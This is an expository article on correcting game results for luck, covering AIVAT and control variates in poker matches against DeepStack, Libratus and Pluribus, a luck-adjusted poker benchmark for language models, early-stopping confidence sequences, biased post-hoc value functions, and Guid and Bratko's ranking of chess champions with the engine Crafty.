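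Burch and colleagues compared the methods in two games, Leduc hold'em and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Leduc hold'em is a tiny poker game used in research, in which each player has one private card and there is one shared card. The table shows how much each method reduced the standard deviation of the results.

| Method | Leduc, both players at equilibrium | Leduc, against random calls and raises | No-limit hold'em, program against itself |
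|---|---|---|---|
| MIVAT | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| MIVAT with averaging over private cards | 45% | 25% | 38% |
| AIVAT, one player's strategy known | 99.8% | 75% | 69% |

The 99.8 percent figure comes from an ideal case in which both players used the strategy that had supplied the values. Those values were much less accurate against an opponent who called or raised at random. Giving AIVAT the random player's strategy as well made the estimate slightly noisier, so that it reduced the noise by 69 percent instead of 75. The extra corrections relied on values for a sensible opponent, so they added more noise than they removed.

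The no-limit values came from a heavily simplified version of the game in which most hands were indistinguishable. Even so, a reduction of 69 percent has the same effect as playing about ten times as many hands. Provost and colleagues report a similar gain from AIVAT in their 2026 poker benchmark.

### Matches between people and programs

These methods matter most when people are involved, because two programs can play millions of hands overnight and a professional can't. In 2015, the program Claudico played four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that each professional played 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers paired the professionals and gave each one the cards that Claudico held against their partner.

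Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. But even after 80,000 hands over 13 days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to Burch and colleagues.

Reversing the cards has other drawbacks. It produces a score for the pair, not for each partner. Davidson and colleagues reanalyzed a 1,000-hand match in which one professional won 4 big blinds per 100 hands and the partner lost 160, so the team's bad score hid a respectable performance. The method also becomes harder to run with more players. A complete six-player version would need 720 people on each team. The International Federation of Poker ran a reduced version with six people per team, which still required 432 pre-shuffled decks for 72 hands. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organizers had to discard the hand at all six.

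#### DeepStack

In late 2016, the program DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. They completed 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95 percent margin of error of 22.0. AIVAT gave almost the same figure, 48.6, with a margin of only 4.0. Burch and colleagues say that it reduced the standard deviation by 85 percent, so the match would have needed 44 times as many hands without it. (The two published margins imply a smaller gain, about 30 times.)

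The uncorrected winnings were already enough to show that DeepStack had beaten the group. AIVAT made the biggest difference to the results for individuals, each of whom had agreed to play just 3,000 hands. These are DeepStack's results against four of those who finished, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| Opponent | DeepStack's winnings | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | +7.0 ± 11.9 |
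| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | +41.1 ± 13.8 |
| Kaishi Sun | +0.5 ± 72.9 | +36.3 ± 11.6 |
| Phil Laak | +77.4 ± 67.7 | +21.2 ± 14.3 |

Lesnoy finished ahead of DeepStack, but the result corrected for luck shows that DeepStack was clearly the better player. Most of Laak's heavy loss was bad luck. After the correction, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who completed their matches, and its lead was statistically significant against all of them except Sturc.

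The value function in this analysis came from DeepStack. Scoring each decision with its estimates would have favored DeepStack, just as a backgammon program rates its own moves as perfect. The same estimates can't shift the average when they are used to correct for luck, and here they made it more precise. Burch and colleagues take the large reduction in noise as a sign that DeepStack understood the game better than earlier programs.

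DeepStack also played 28 matches that each continued until one side had all the chips. Each side won 14, so DeepStack's estimated chance of winning was 50 percent, plus or minus 20 points. Applying AIVAT with a very simple value function, each player's share of the chips, changed the estimate to 59 percent, plus or minus 1.8 points. The corrected estimate is more precise because it uses the many deals and decisions in each match, while a count of wins uses only the final result.

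#### Libratus

A few weeks later, the program Libratus played four specialists in two-player poker for 20 days. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. A program no better than its opponents would do that well by chance about once in 5,000 matches. That calculation treats the hands as independent, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge isn't quite right, because both sides adapted during the match.

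Burch and colleagues, who include DeepStack's developers, write that the Libratus match used simpler corrections for luck and took almost three weeks of full-time play to establish a result against the group, whereas DeepStack needed a few hours against each person. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, reply that DeepStack's opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game.

AIVAT made the estimate of DeepStack's margin more precise, but it could not correct for the strength of its opponents. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) imply in *DeepStack* that a player who folds every hand loses about 75 big blinds per 100 hands. DeepStack's opponents lost on average at nearly two-thirds of that rate, so they were probably having trouble with the format. DeepStack's margin, more than three times Libratus's, therefore doesn't show that it was the stronger program.

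#### Pluribus

In the main 2019 experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against five professionals at a time, chosen each day from a group of 13. Kim and Sandholm's analysis of the published hands shows that it lost about 700 big blinds. Brown and Sandholm nevertheless concluded in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it was the better player.

| Estimate | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
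|---|---|---|
| Actual winnings | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| Corrected for the cards only (MIVAT) | −9.8 | 8.5 |
| Corrected with AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |

These figures are consistent with one another. With a standard error of 8.8, a program whose true win rate was 4.8 would lose chips over 10,000 hands about 29 percent of the time. It would do at least as badly as Pluribus did about 9 percent of the time, so a result that bad would be unlucky but not remarkable.

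Correcting for the cards alone barely helped, so most of the improvement probably came from knowing Pluribus's strategy. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm explain that Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has. This gave them all the probabilities they needed for the correction. They couldn't get the same probabilities for the professionals, so they could say little about how well any one professional had played.

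The evidence from this experiment is good but not overwhelming. The corrected win rate is 1.9 standard errors above zero, just short of the usual threshold of about two. Brown and Sandholm report a 2.8 percent probability of doing this well by chance, using a test that considers only whether Pluribus was winning. A test that also considered whether it was losing would put the probability at 5.6 percent.

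A second experiment supports the conclusion. Two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost an average of 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. To reduce the noise further, Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the professional's seat and subtracted that copy's result. This result was also a control variate, because a copy playing against identical opponents has an expected result of zero.

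### Playing to the estimator

Players who know how they will be judged may change how they play. A chess player who wanted a low centipawn loss could aim for quiet positions and avoid setting traps, even if this won fewer games. Players can't gain this way under an unbiased luck correction, because the average corrected result equals the average actual result for every way of playing. They can raise their corrected average only by raising their actual average. Burch and colleagues cite this as an important reason to insist on an unbiased method.

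Suppose the agent in the coin example can take a sure +2 instead of flipping the coin, which is worth +1 on average. An evaluator with crude guesses of +6 and −6 will still give the flip an average corrected result of +1. An agent that aims only to maximize its corrected result will therefore take the sure +2, which is the right decision.

If the evaluator wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the average guess becomes 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = +1.2, which adds 1.2 to every flip's corrected result. The average corrected result rises to +2.2, so the agent can get a better score by making the worse decision. The bias equals the error in the probability, 0.1, multiplied by the difference between the two guesses, 12, and more flips won't reduce it.

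In the Pluribus experiment, the professionals earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their luck-adjusted win rates. If the luck adjustment had been biased, they could have earned more by exploiting its errors than by playing good poker.

An unbiased adjustment only ensures that scores are correct on average. If a prize goes to whoever has the highest score, a player who is behind may gain from wild risks, because they make an extreme score more likely. Brown and Sandholm didn't tell the players their adjusted win rates until the experiment was over, so no player knew whether they were behind.

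### What the evaluator has to know

When a correction covers an agent's own choices, the evaluator must rely on the probabilities the agent reports. If a program reported bluffing 10 percent of the time but actually bluffed 20 percent, the corrections would no longer cancel out, and the result would be biased in the same way as with the misjudged coin.

Evaluators can sometimes subtract luck without a complete list of odds. White and Bowling suggest that in a complicated simulation, such as robot soccer, an evaluator would only need to find each point where the software calls its random number generator and compare the situation before and after the call.

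Davidson and colleagues' method, Baseline, needs no explicit probabilities, only a way to replay the same random events. An available program plays against copies of itself with the same cards, and its result in each seat serves as the control variate. If one player's gain is always another's loss, and every player is equally likely to get each seat, the program's average result must be zero. In the 1,000-hand match, this method reduced the standard error for each professional by about 18 percent without needing a partner.

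Baseline also reduced the standard error in a simulated market where programs competed to buy advertising. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to 53 percent, depending on which program was being evaluated and which one supplied the baseline. As with any control variate, a poor choice of baseline wasted effort but didn't bias the results toward any program.

A result corrected for luck still applies only to the opponents the agent faced. A program might beat 33 professionals who had never seen it and then lose to one who had studied how it plays.

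A corrected result also doesn't show whether any single decision was good. If the evaluator's guesses are +6 for heads and −6 for tails, the same decision to flip the coin gets +5 after heads and −3 after tails. The two corrected results match only if the evaluator's estimate of how much the coin matters is exactly right, and an evaluator that accurate could have valued the decision without a correction.

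White and Bowling call the part of a result that comes from the players' actions "skill", but it also includes the opponents' mistakes, as net skill does in backgammon.

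## Luck-adjusted tests of language models at poker

When the opponent makes hardly any mistakes, a luck-adjusted result mostly reflects the agent's own mistakes. The GTO Wizard Benchmark uses this to test large language models. Each model plays two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium strategy. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100.

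An equilibrium player would at least break even against GTO Wizard AI in the long run, so an agent that loses 16 bb/100 after the luck adjustment is losing about 0.16 big blinds per hand through its own errors.

### Five thousand hands each

Provost and colleagues published results for 14 models and settings in March 2026. Each played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received a written description of the hand and had no calculators or other tools. The table shows some of their results, and those of two simple programs, in bb/100.

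| Agent | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Actual result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 | $1,915 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 | $72 |
| Grok 4 (high reasoning) | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 | $612 |
| Always folds if it can | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 | – |
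| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 | $403 |
| Plays at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 | – |

(The standard errors come from the benchmark's detailed results. Its summary table gives one standard error for some models and about two for others.)

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. The top three models are too close to rank. GPT-5.3 finished 4.3 bb/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but the standard error is about 5.3. Its lead of 14.8 bb/100 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much more convincing, with a standard error of 3.8.

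Testing all 14 cost $5,208. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost 38 cents per hand, compared with 1.4 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More expensive models didn't always play better. Grok 4 cost over eight times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost about twice as much.

### How a win became a loss

Two of the models in the table finished ahead of a superhuman opponent, and the luck adjustment turned both wins into clear losses. The benchmark's detailed results show how this happened for GPT-5.4:

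1. It actually won 29.1 bb/100.
2. Averaging over the private cards that GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to 5.5.
3. Subtracting 9.6 for luck in the cards leaves −4.1.
4. Subtracting 13.8 for luck in GTO Wizard AI's random choices leaves −17.8.

The last step uses GTO Wizard AI's own action probabilities. Brown and Sandholm knew Pluribus's probabilities when they tested it, whereas the evaluator here doesn't know the language model's, because the model's output doesn't include how often it would have chosen each action. Any luck in the model's choices therefore stays in the result, but the model can't bias the correction by giving false probabilities.

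### What the models got wrong

Some errors came from misreading the cards and had little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 percent of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. GPT-4 once misread three fives among the shared cards as five of a kind, which is impossible with an ordinary deck. In another hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a full house but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen with no pair.

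The models also varied their play too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its best hands. An observant opponent would learn to fold against those raises. The benchmark can't detect these frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, so GPT-5.3 could lose much more than 16 bb/100 to an opponent that studied its habits.

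### PokerSkill

A language model can often explain a poker principle and then fail to apply it. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tried to close this gap with rules written by experienced players. Before each decision, ordinary software classifies the model's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, then gives the model the relevant advice and a short list of reasonable actions. The model chooses an action without consulting a solver, although the players who wrote the rules drew on solver-based theory.

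The researchers tested three models against GTO Wizard AI for at least 5,000 hands each. These are the luck-adjusted results in bb/100:

| Agent | Ordinary instructions | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules without a language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

PokerSkill cut the models' losses by 49 to 61 percent. It is less clear how much the models contributed beyond the rules. The paper's main table indicates that the margins are single standard errors, though an appendix calls them 95 percent ranges. If the table is right, only GPT-5.5 did clearly better than the rules alone. The rules-only program always took the first action on its list, so a better way of choosing might have narrowed the gap.

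According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model had beaten the program by June 2026. Newer models may do better than those tested here.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The leaderboard updates every hour and every extra hand costs money, so a developer might watch the score and stop as soon as it looks convincing. Stopping this way can produce a misleading result even when the luck correction is unbiased.

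An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true average if it is checked once, after a number of hands chosen in advance. Each extra check raises the chance of at least one miss. Checking after 1,000 hands and again after 2,000 raises it to about 8 percent. If the checks continue indefinitely, the interval will eventually exclude the true average.

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured how often repeated checking produces false claims, using 71,439 luck-adjusted hands that 15 language-model setups had played against GTO Wizard AI. They shifted the results so that every setup averaged zero, then drew hands at random to create 2,000 simulated agents. An evaluator who checked an ordinary confidence interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th would have wrongly declared 61 percent of these agents winners or losers. Half of those false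 claims came within 59 hands.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every hand, with at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the true average, so the evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason.

One way to understand it is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim. Suppose every result lies between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the average is 0.5. The gambler starts with $1, and each result *Z* multiplies the money by

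1 + 0.5 × (*Z* − 0.5).

A result of 1 turns $1 into $1.25, and a result of 0 turns it into $0.75. If the claim is true, the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the gambler plays, because a higher chance would make the bet profitable on average. If the true average is 0.7 and every result is 0 or 1, the money will typically reach $40 after about 53 results.

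The evaluator runs such a bet against every possible average and rules out an average once the bet against it reaches $40. A second set of bets does the same for cases where the true average is below the claimed one. The averages that neither set rules out form the interval. Each set has at most a one-in-40 chance of ever ruling out the true average, so the interval has at most a 5 percent chance of ever excluding it.

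This freedom requires a wider interval. Li and colleagues' main version estimates the spread of results from the hands played so far. With their default settings, its interval after 1,000 hands is about 55 percent wider than an ordinary one.

### What the correction saves

The luck correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 in Li and colleagues' data. Estimating an agent's average to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it. These figures differ because when a run stops depends on how the estimated spread changes during the run, as well as on the spread over all the hands.

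However, one big blind per hand, or 100 bb/100, is a very loose target. It is larger than the gap between the best model in the benchmark and a program that always folds. Comparing good models takes many more hands. After 5,000 hands, an ordinary 95 percent interval for GPT-5.3 extends about 6 bb/100 either way. Narrowing it to 2 bb/100 either way would take nine times as many hands and cost about $9,400.

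Early stopping is more useful for detecting large differences. When Li and colleagues gave their imaginary agents an advantage of 10 bb/100, the confidence sequence detected it within 5,000 hands for 81 percent of them, typically after about 960 hands. It detected an advantage of 20 bb/100 for all of them, typically after 173 hands.

These results come from a version whose 5 percent error rate is guaranteed only in the long run. It declared an advantage or disadvantage for 10.4 percent of the imaginary agents that had neither, which is far below 61 percent but about twice the guaranteed rate. In Leduc hold'em, settings chosen using separate simulations kept the error rate at or below 2 percent. An evaluator using the method for full poker would need a similar check.

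### Why the exact version gains so little

Li and colleagues also tested a version with an exact guarantee for any number of hands. In this version, the correction reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only 1.37.

The exact version has to allow for rare, very large results that haven't happened yet, because low variance so far doesn't rule them out. Suppose an agent loses an extra 200 big blinds once in every 1,000 hands on average. This lowers its win rate by 20 bb/100, but there is a 37 percent chance that the loss won't happen in the first 1,000 hands.

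The betting example shows how this slows the evaluator down. Results in this game can range from −200 to +200 big blinds, so a difference of one big blind covers only 1/400 of the scale. The exact method limits the size of each bet to the 0.5 used above, so a difference of one big blind increases the gambler's money by just 0.125 percent per hand. At that rate, turning $1 into $40 takes about 2,950 hands, even if luck correction has removed all the noise. In general, the margin after *t* hands can't be smaller than

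4 × *B* × ln(40) / *t*,

where *B* is the largest possible win or loss. Reducing the variance has no effect on this limit.

Even the figure of 1.37 isn't guaranteed. The starting stacks limit the actual result to 200 big blinds, but a corrected result could exceed that, although the largest in the data was about 154. In Leduc hold'em, the researchers proved a limit of 117 chips for corrected results, compared with 13 for actual results. With a limit nine times as large, the exact method needs at least nine times as many hands to reach its smallest possible margin. Correcting for luck can therefore slow exact testing if the limit on corrected results is too loose.

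### Why the reported savings differ

Papers report different savings from AIVAT, with factors of 10, 30 and 54. Some of the confusion comes from comparing standard deviations with variances. The number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, so reducing the standard deviation to a third cuts the number of hands to a ninth.

The tenfold figure that Provost and colleagues quote matches the original self-play test by Burch and colleagues. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports nearly the same figure from a million hands of self-play by another small program. It also reports that the method worked better for DeepStack and that more accurate values reduce the noise further.

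The PokerSkill paper by Li and colleagues gives a factor of about 30 for GTO Wizard's version, without showing the calculation. It compares the corrected results with "raw duplicate outcomes". If those came from replaying the same cards with the players swapped, they would already contain less luck, which would make the correction look less effective. The AV-AIVAT paper by Li and colleagues measured the factor of 54 by comparing the actual and corrected results of every hand. The factor ranged from 24 to 86 across individual setups, so a figure of 30 isn't surprising for some agents.

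The AV-AIVAT paper describes a correction based on the tested agent's probabilities, but its no-limit data came from GTO Wizard, which bases the correction on its own probabilities. The mathematics is the same, but how much the correction helps depends on how much of the luck comes from the player whose probabilities are known.

Precision also depends on how the tested agent plays. Over the same 5,000 hands, the standard error was 2.3 bb/100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1 bb/100 for GPT-4. GPT-4 would need about 32 times as many hands to match Gemini's precision.

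A factor of 54 would also explain how GPT-5.4 could beat a much stronger opponent. The standard error of the model's actual winnings would be about 27 bb/100, so a win of 29 bb/100 would be weak evidence that it was the better player.

### Choosing the values after the games

An unbiased correction can still produce absurd results if somebody chooses the value function after seeing the games. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this in May 2026 with the 10,000 hands Pluribus played against professionals. They corrected only for the cards, because Pluribus's action probabilities aren't public. Their value function had a separate adjustable number for each situation that a deal had or could have produced. They then used a standard optimization method to change those numbers step by step to reach a chosen goal.

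In the first experiment, the only goal was to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, which is how White and Bowling train their value functions. But the corrected results showed all 14 players winning more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Pluribus appeared to win 206 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.5, although it had lost 7 bb/100.

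In the second experiment, Kim and Sandholm deliberately tried to make each player look like a winner, and then like a loser. After only ten rounds of adjustment, one value function put Pluribus 93 standard errors above zero and another put it 95 below. They managed the same for every professional, with at least 19 standard errors in each direction. (By comparison, the published result for Pluribus was 1.9 standard errors above zero.)

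This doesn't contradict the proof that the correction is right on average, because the proof assumes that the value function is the same whichever card comes next. A value function chosen after the cards are dealt depends on those cards, so the corrections no longer average zero.

Suppose the evaluator waits for each flip of the earlier coin, which pays +11 for heads and −9 for tails, then assigns a guess of −10 to the side that came up and +10 to the other. The adjusted scores are 11 + 10 = +21 for heads and −9 + 10 = +1 for tails, which average +11. If the evaluator had used either set of guesses for every flip, the average would have been the correct +1.

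Kim and Sandholm used one value function for all the hands in each test, but it had so many adjustable numbers that the effect was similar. Detailed poker situations rarely repeat, so the optimizer could change one hand's result with little effect on the others. On new hands, the same value function would again give results that are right on average, though probably very noisy.

The first experiment shows that even an honest evaluator, trying only to reduce noise, could get a precise but completely wrong answer by fitting a flexible value function to the games being judged. White and Bowling avoided this by testing their value functions on separate hands. Kim and Sandholm say they know of no published result with this flaw, and they don't dispute the finding that Pluribus was the better player.

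### Fixing the values in advance

Kim and Sandholm's rule is to fix the value function before seeing the games it will correct. Li and colleagues prove that a slightly looser rule also works, in which the evaluator may update the value function during a match, but only from past games. For example, the values for hand 100 can use hands 1 to 99, but not hand 100 itself. The evaluator must also decide whether to correct for an event before seeing how it turns out.

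Updating the value function can reduce the number of hands needed when its original values are based on the wrong kind of opponent. In one Leduc test, a function updated from past hands to reflect the opponent's habits reached the target precision after a median of 2,280 hands. A fixed function took 3,078, and one given the opponent's strategy took 1,786.

In trying to improve the correction, Kim and Sandholm used another way to keep training and evaluation apart. They divided the Pluribus hands into ten groups and corrected each group with values learned from the other nine. They also gave less weight to hands whose values were uncertain. The actual results had a standard error of 8.8 bb/100. The unweighted correction raised it to 9.9, and weighting lowered it to 7.5. Weighting therefore reduced the number of hands needed for the same precision by 43 percent compared with the unweighted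 correction, but by only about 27 percent compared with no correction. Weighting can introduce bias if the uncertain hands tend to be especially good or bad for the player.

Anyone relying on a luck-adjusted result therefore needs to know when the evaluator chose the values. Li and colleagues recommend publishing every corrected result, the stopping rule and a record of each update to the value function. From the corrected results alone, others can check whether the evaluator stopped too early, but not whether somebody tuned the values to favor one player.

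## Chess players judged by a weaker engine

Chess has no known odds that can be used to correct results for luck, so judging decisions separately from results requires scoring the moves against a reference. In 2006, Guid and Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, compared 14 world champions using the chess engine Crafty, which was rated about 2620 and was weaker than many of the players.

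### Crafty's ranking

*Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes the method, which used games from world championship matches between 1886 and 2006. Crafty skipped the opening moves, which engines judged poorly and which modern champions know much better than earlier ones did. From the 12th move on, it searched every position to fixed depths of 2 to 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player).

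Each champion's score was an average centipawn loss. Guid and Bratko left out positions where Crafty put both its own choice and the move played more than two pawns from equality. The analysis kept 36 computers busy for more than ten days. These are the results at 12 plies, where a blunder is a move that loses about a pawn or more:

| Champion | Average loss (centipawns) | Blunders |
|---|---|---|
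| Capablanca | 10.1 | 1.3% |
| Kramnik | 10.7 | 1.3% |
| Karpov | 12.7 | 1.7% |
| Kasparov | 13.0 | 2.1% |
| Spassky | 13.3 | 2.1% |
| Petrosian | 13.5 | 1.7% |
| Alekhine | 13.7 | 2.3% |
| Smyslov | 13.8 | 1.8% |
| Lasker | 14.0 | 2.6% |
| Tal | 14.6 | 3.0% |
| Fischer | 15.4 | 3.5% |
| Botvinnik | 16.0 | 2.9% |
| Euwe | 17.3 | 4.0% |
| Steinitz | 22.6 | 5.6% |

Many readers were surprised that Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, ranked first. He did so partly because he liked simple positions. To measure a position's difficulty, Guid and Bratko recorded each time Crafty's top move changed as it searched deeper, and added up how much better the new top move was than the second-best move. Champions made larger errors in positions with higher totals, and Capablanca faced far fewer such positions than Tal did. When the researchers estimated how everyone would have done with Tal's mix of easy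 and difficult positions, Kramnik overtook Capablanca and Fischer rose from 11th to fifth.

This adjustment also depends on Crafty. If it misses the key idea in a position at every search depth, its preferred move never changes and the position counts as easy.

### Riis's objections

The chess news site ChessBase republished the study, and a few days later it ran a fierce review by the computer scientist Søren Riis, who compared the method to asking a tone-deaf judge to choose the greatest composer. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), Riis pointed out that the method would rank a copy of the same 12-ply Crafty above every champion, because the copy would always choose Crafty's preferred move and its average loss would be zero. Riis also expected Crafty to rank stronger engines roughly in reverse order of strength, since the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty.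 On this view, the study's ranking showed which champion played most like Crafty.

The point about the copy is certainly right. *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* (Haworth, 2007) adds that the 12-ply version would also score any deeper search by Crafty as worse than its own. Such disagreements are common. Guid cites an experiment in which Crafty changed its choice of move in more than 10 percent of positions even at a depth of 18 plies. The predicted reverse order is less certain, because a stronger engine would also avoid some mistakes that Crafty can detect.

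Riis gave examples of great moves that Crafty marked as errors. In Zurich in 2001, Kasparov played the bishop move Bh6 against Nigel Short, which Riis thought might be the only way to win. At 12 plies, Crafty penalized the move by more than two pawns and didn't rank it among its top 20. Crafty also penalized Fischer 41 centipawns for a rook move against Bent Larsen that, according to Riis, was the only move that clearly won.

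Neither game was part of a championship match, so these two mistakes didn't affect the ranking, but similar ones could have. A single wrong penalty of 200 centipawns in every 1,000 moves would raise a player's average loss by 0.2 centipawns, which is nearly the whole gap between Karpov and Kasparov. Such mistakes are much less likely to explain the gap between Capablanca and Steinitz, because that would take more than 60 of them per 1,000 moves.

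### Why a weak evaluator can get the order right

Guid and Bratko replied with a simple mathematical model. In it, every position has one best move and *N* inferior ones. The player finds the best move with probability *P*, and the engine finds it with probability *C*. When either errs, each inferior move is equally likely. The engine's errors are independent of the player's.

The engine credits the player with a correct move whenever the two agree. This can happen in two ways:

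1. Both find the best move, with probability *P* × *C*.
2. Both err, with probability (1 − *P*) × (1 − *C*), and happen to choose the same inferior move, which has a further probability of 1/*N*.

The player's apparent success rate, *P*′, is therefore

*P*′ = *P* × *C* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *C*) / *N*.

If an engine finds the best move 70 percent of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, a player who finds the best move 90 percent of the time appears to find it 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 63.3 percent of the time. Players whose true rates are 80 and 70 percent get 56.6 and 49.9 percent. All three figures are far too low, but they rank the players correctly. The player who is as weak as the engine gets no advantage from that and still comes last.

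Haworth worked out how the apparent rate changes with the true one. For each percentage point that a player improves, the apparent rate changes by

[(*N* + 1) × *C* − 1] / *N*

points, or 0.67 in the example. This is positive whenever *C* is greater than 1/(*N* + 1), which is how often an engine would find the best move by picking at random. With ten inferior moves, that is about 9 percent. On these assumptions, any engine that does better than guessing will rank players correctly if it scores enough positions.

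An engine that does worse than guessing will rank chess players in exactly the reverse order. Haworth credits Ken McKinnon with an extreme example in which every position has two moves and the engine always picks the wrong one. A player who is right 90 percent of the time then appears to be right 10 percent of the time, and the worst player is ranked first.

A weak engine that does better than guessing needs more data than a stronger one. The table shows roughly how many positions each player must face before the 90 percent player's lead over the 80 percent player reaches two standard errors.

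| How often the engine finds the best move | Apparent rates of the two players | Positions needed per player |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% and 80% | 100 |
| 70% | 63.3% and 56.6% | 430 |
| 20% | 18.8% and 17.6% | 8,300 |
| 10% | 9.9% and 9.8% | 710,000 |

Guid and Bratko acknowledged that the model also differs from the study it was meant to defend. The model counts how often the player and the engine choose the same move, whereas the study's main ranking measures how much the player's moves lose compared with the engine's. Ranked by agreement alone, Petrosian comes last among the champions. He matched Crafty on 48.3 percent of moves, behind even Steinitz on 50.2 percent, although only Capablanca and Kramnik blundered less often than he did.

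Players differ in how often they face positions where one move is clearly best, and Petrosian often had several good moves to choose from. When Guid and Bratko adjusted for this, Petrosian moved ahead of Steinitz but still ranked second-last. The model doesn't account for these differences because it assumes that each player's chance of success is the same in every position.

### When the evaluator and the players err together

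The copy of Crafty does so well because it makes the same errors as the evaluator. If Crafty finds the best move 70 percent of the time, so does the copy. The formula gives a 70 percent player an apparent rate of 49.9 percent, but the copy's apparent rate is 100 percent.

The ranking can be wrong even when players don't copy the engine, because the engine may fail in the positions that separate strong players from weaker ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70 percent of positions are easy, and that the engine and all the players get them right. The other 30 percent are hard, and the engine always gets them wrong. As before, there are ten inferior moves, and players who err choose among them at random.

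The strongest player errs on a third of the hard positions, or 10 percent of all positions. The engine credits this player with all the easy positions, which make up 70 percent of the total. In the hard ones, it gives credit only when the player makes the same mistake as the engine, which happens in a tenth of the player's errors, or 1 percent of all positions. The player's apparent rate is therefore 70 + 1 = 71 percent. The weakest player errs on every hard position and so matches the engine's mistake three times as often. This player's apparent rate is 70 + 3 = 73 percent, higher than the strongest player's.

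The last column of the table assumes that one wrong move in each hard position is especially tempting. The engine always chooses that move, and players choose it in half of their errors.

| Player's true success rate | Independent errors | Engine always wrong in hard positions | The same, with a tempting wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.3% | 71% | 75% |
| 80% | 56.6% | 72% | 80% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 73% | 85% |

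In all three cases, the engine finds the best move 70 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if it guessed. That average is misleading because the players differ only in the hard positions, where the engine never finds the best move. To rank two players correctly, the engine has to do better than guessing in the positions where one outplays the other.

Real players also differ in easier positions, which helps the engine rank them correctly. In the version without a tempting move, the ranking is correct as long as more than one-eleventh of the better player's advantage comes from positions the engine evaluates correctly. In the version with one, that share must be more than a third.

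Crafty may have been able to tell some champions apart because even world champions occasionally make mistakes that a much weaker engine can detect, and some make them more often than others. Steinitz blundered on 5.6 percent of moves and Capablanca on 1.3 percent. If each blunder worsened the position by at least about a pawn, Steinitz's extra blunders account for at least 4 of the 12.5 centipawns between their averages. Players who almost never make an obvious mistake are harder to rank, because they differ mostly in positions where the engine's own evaluations are doubtful.

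*Chess Performance Benchmarking*, by Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, states the independence condition in terms of covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If the engine's errors are independent of the player's, their covariance is zero. It may not always be zero, for example if the engine's developers tuned it using the games of a player it is judging. Regan and colleagues concluded that Crafty's ability to rank players stronger than itself was counterintuitive and still needed to be justified.

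### Searching deeper and sampling again

Changing the engine's strength is one way to test the ranking. Guid cites early experiments in which searching one ply deeper made an engine more than 200 rating points stronger, though the gains shrink at greater depths. Crafty is therefore much weaker at 2 plies than at 12.

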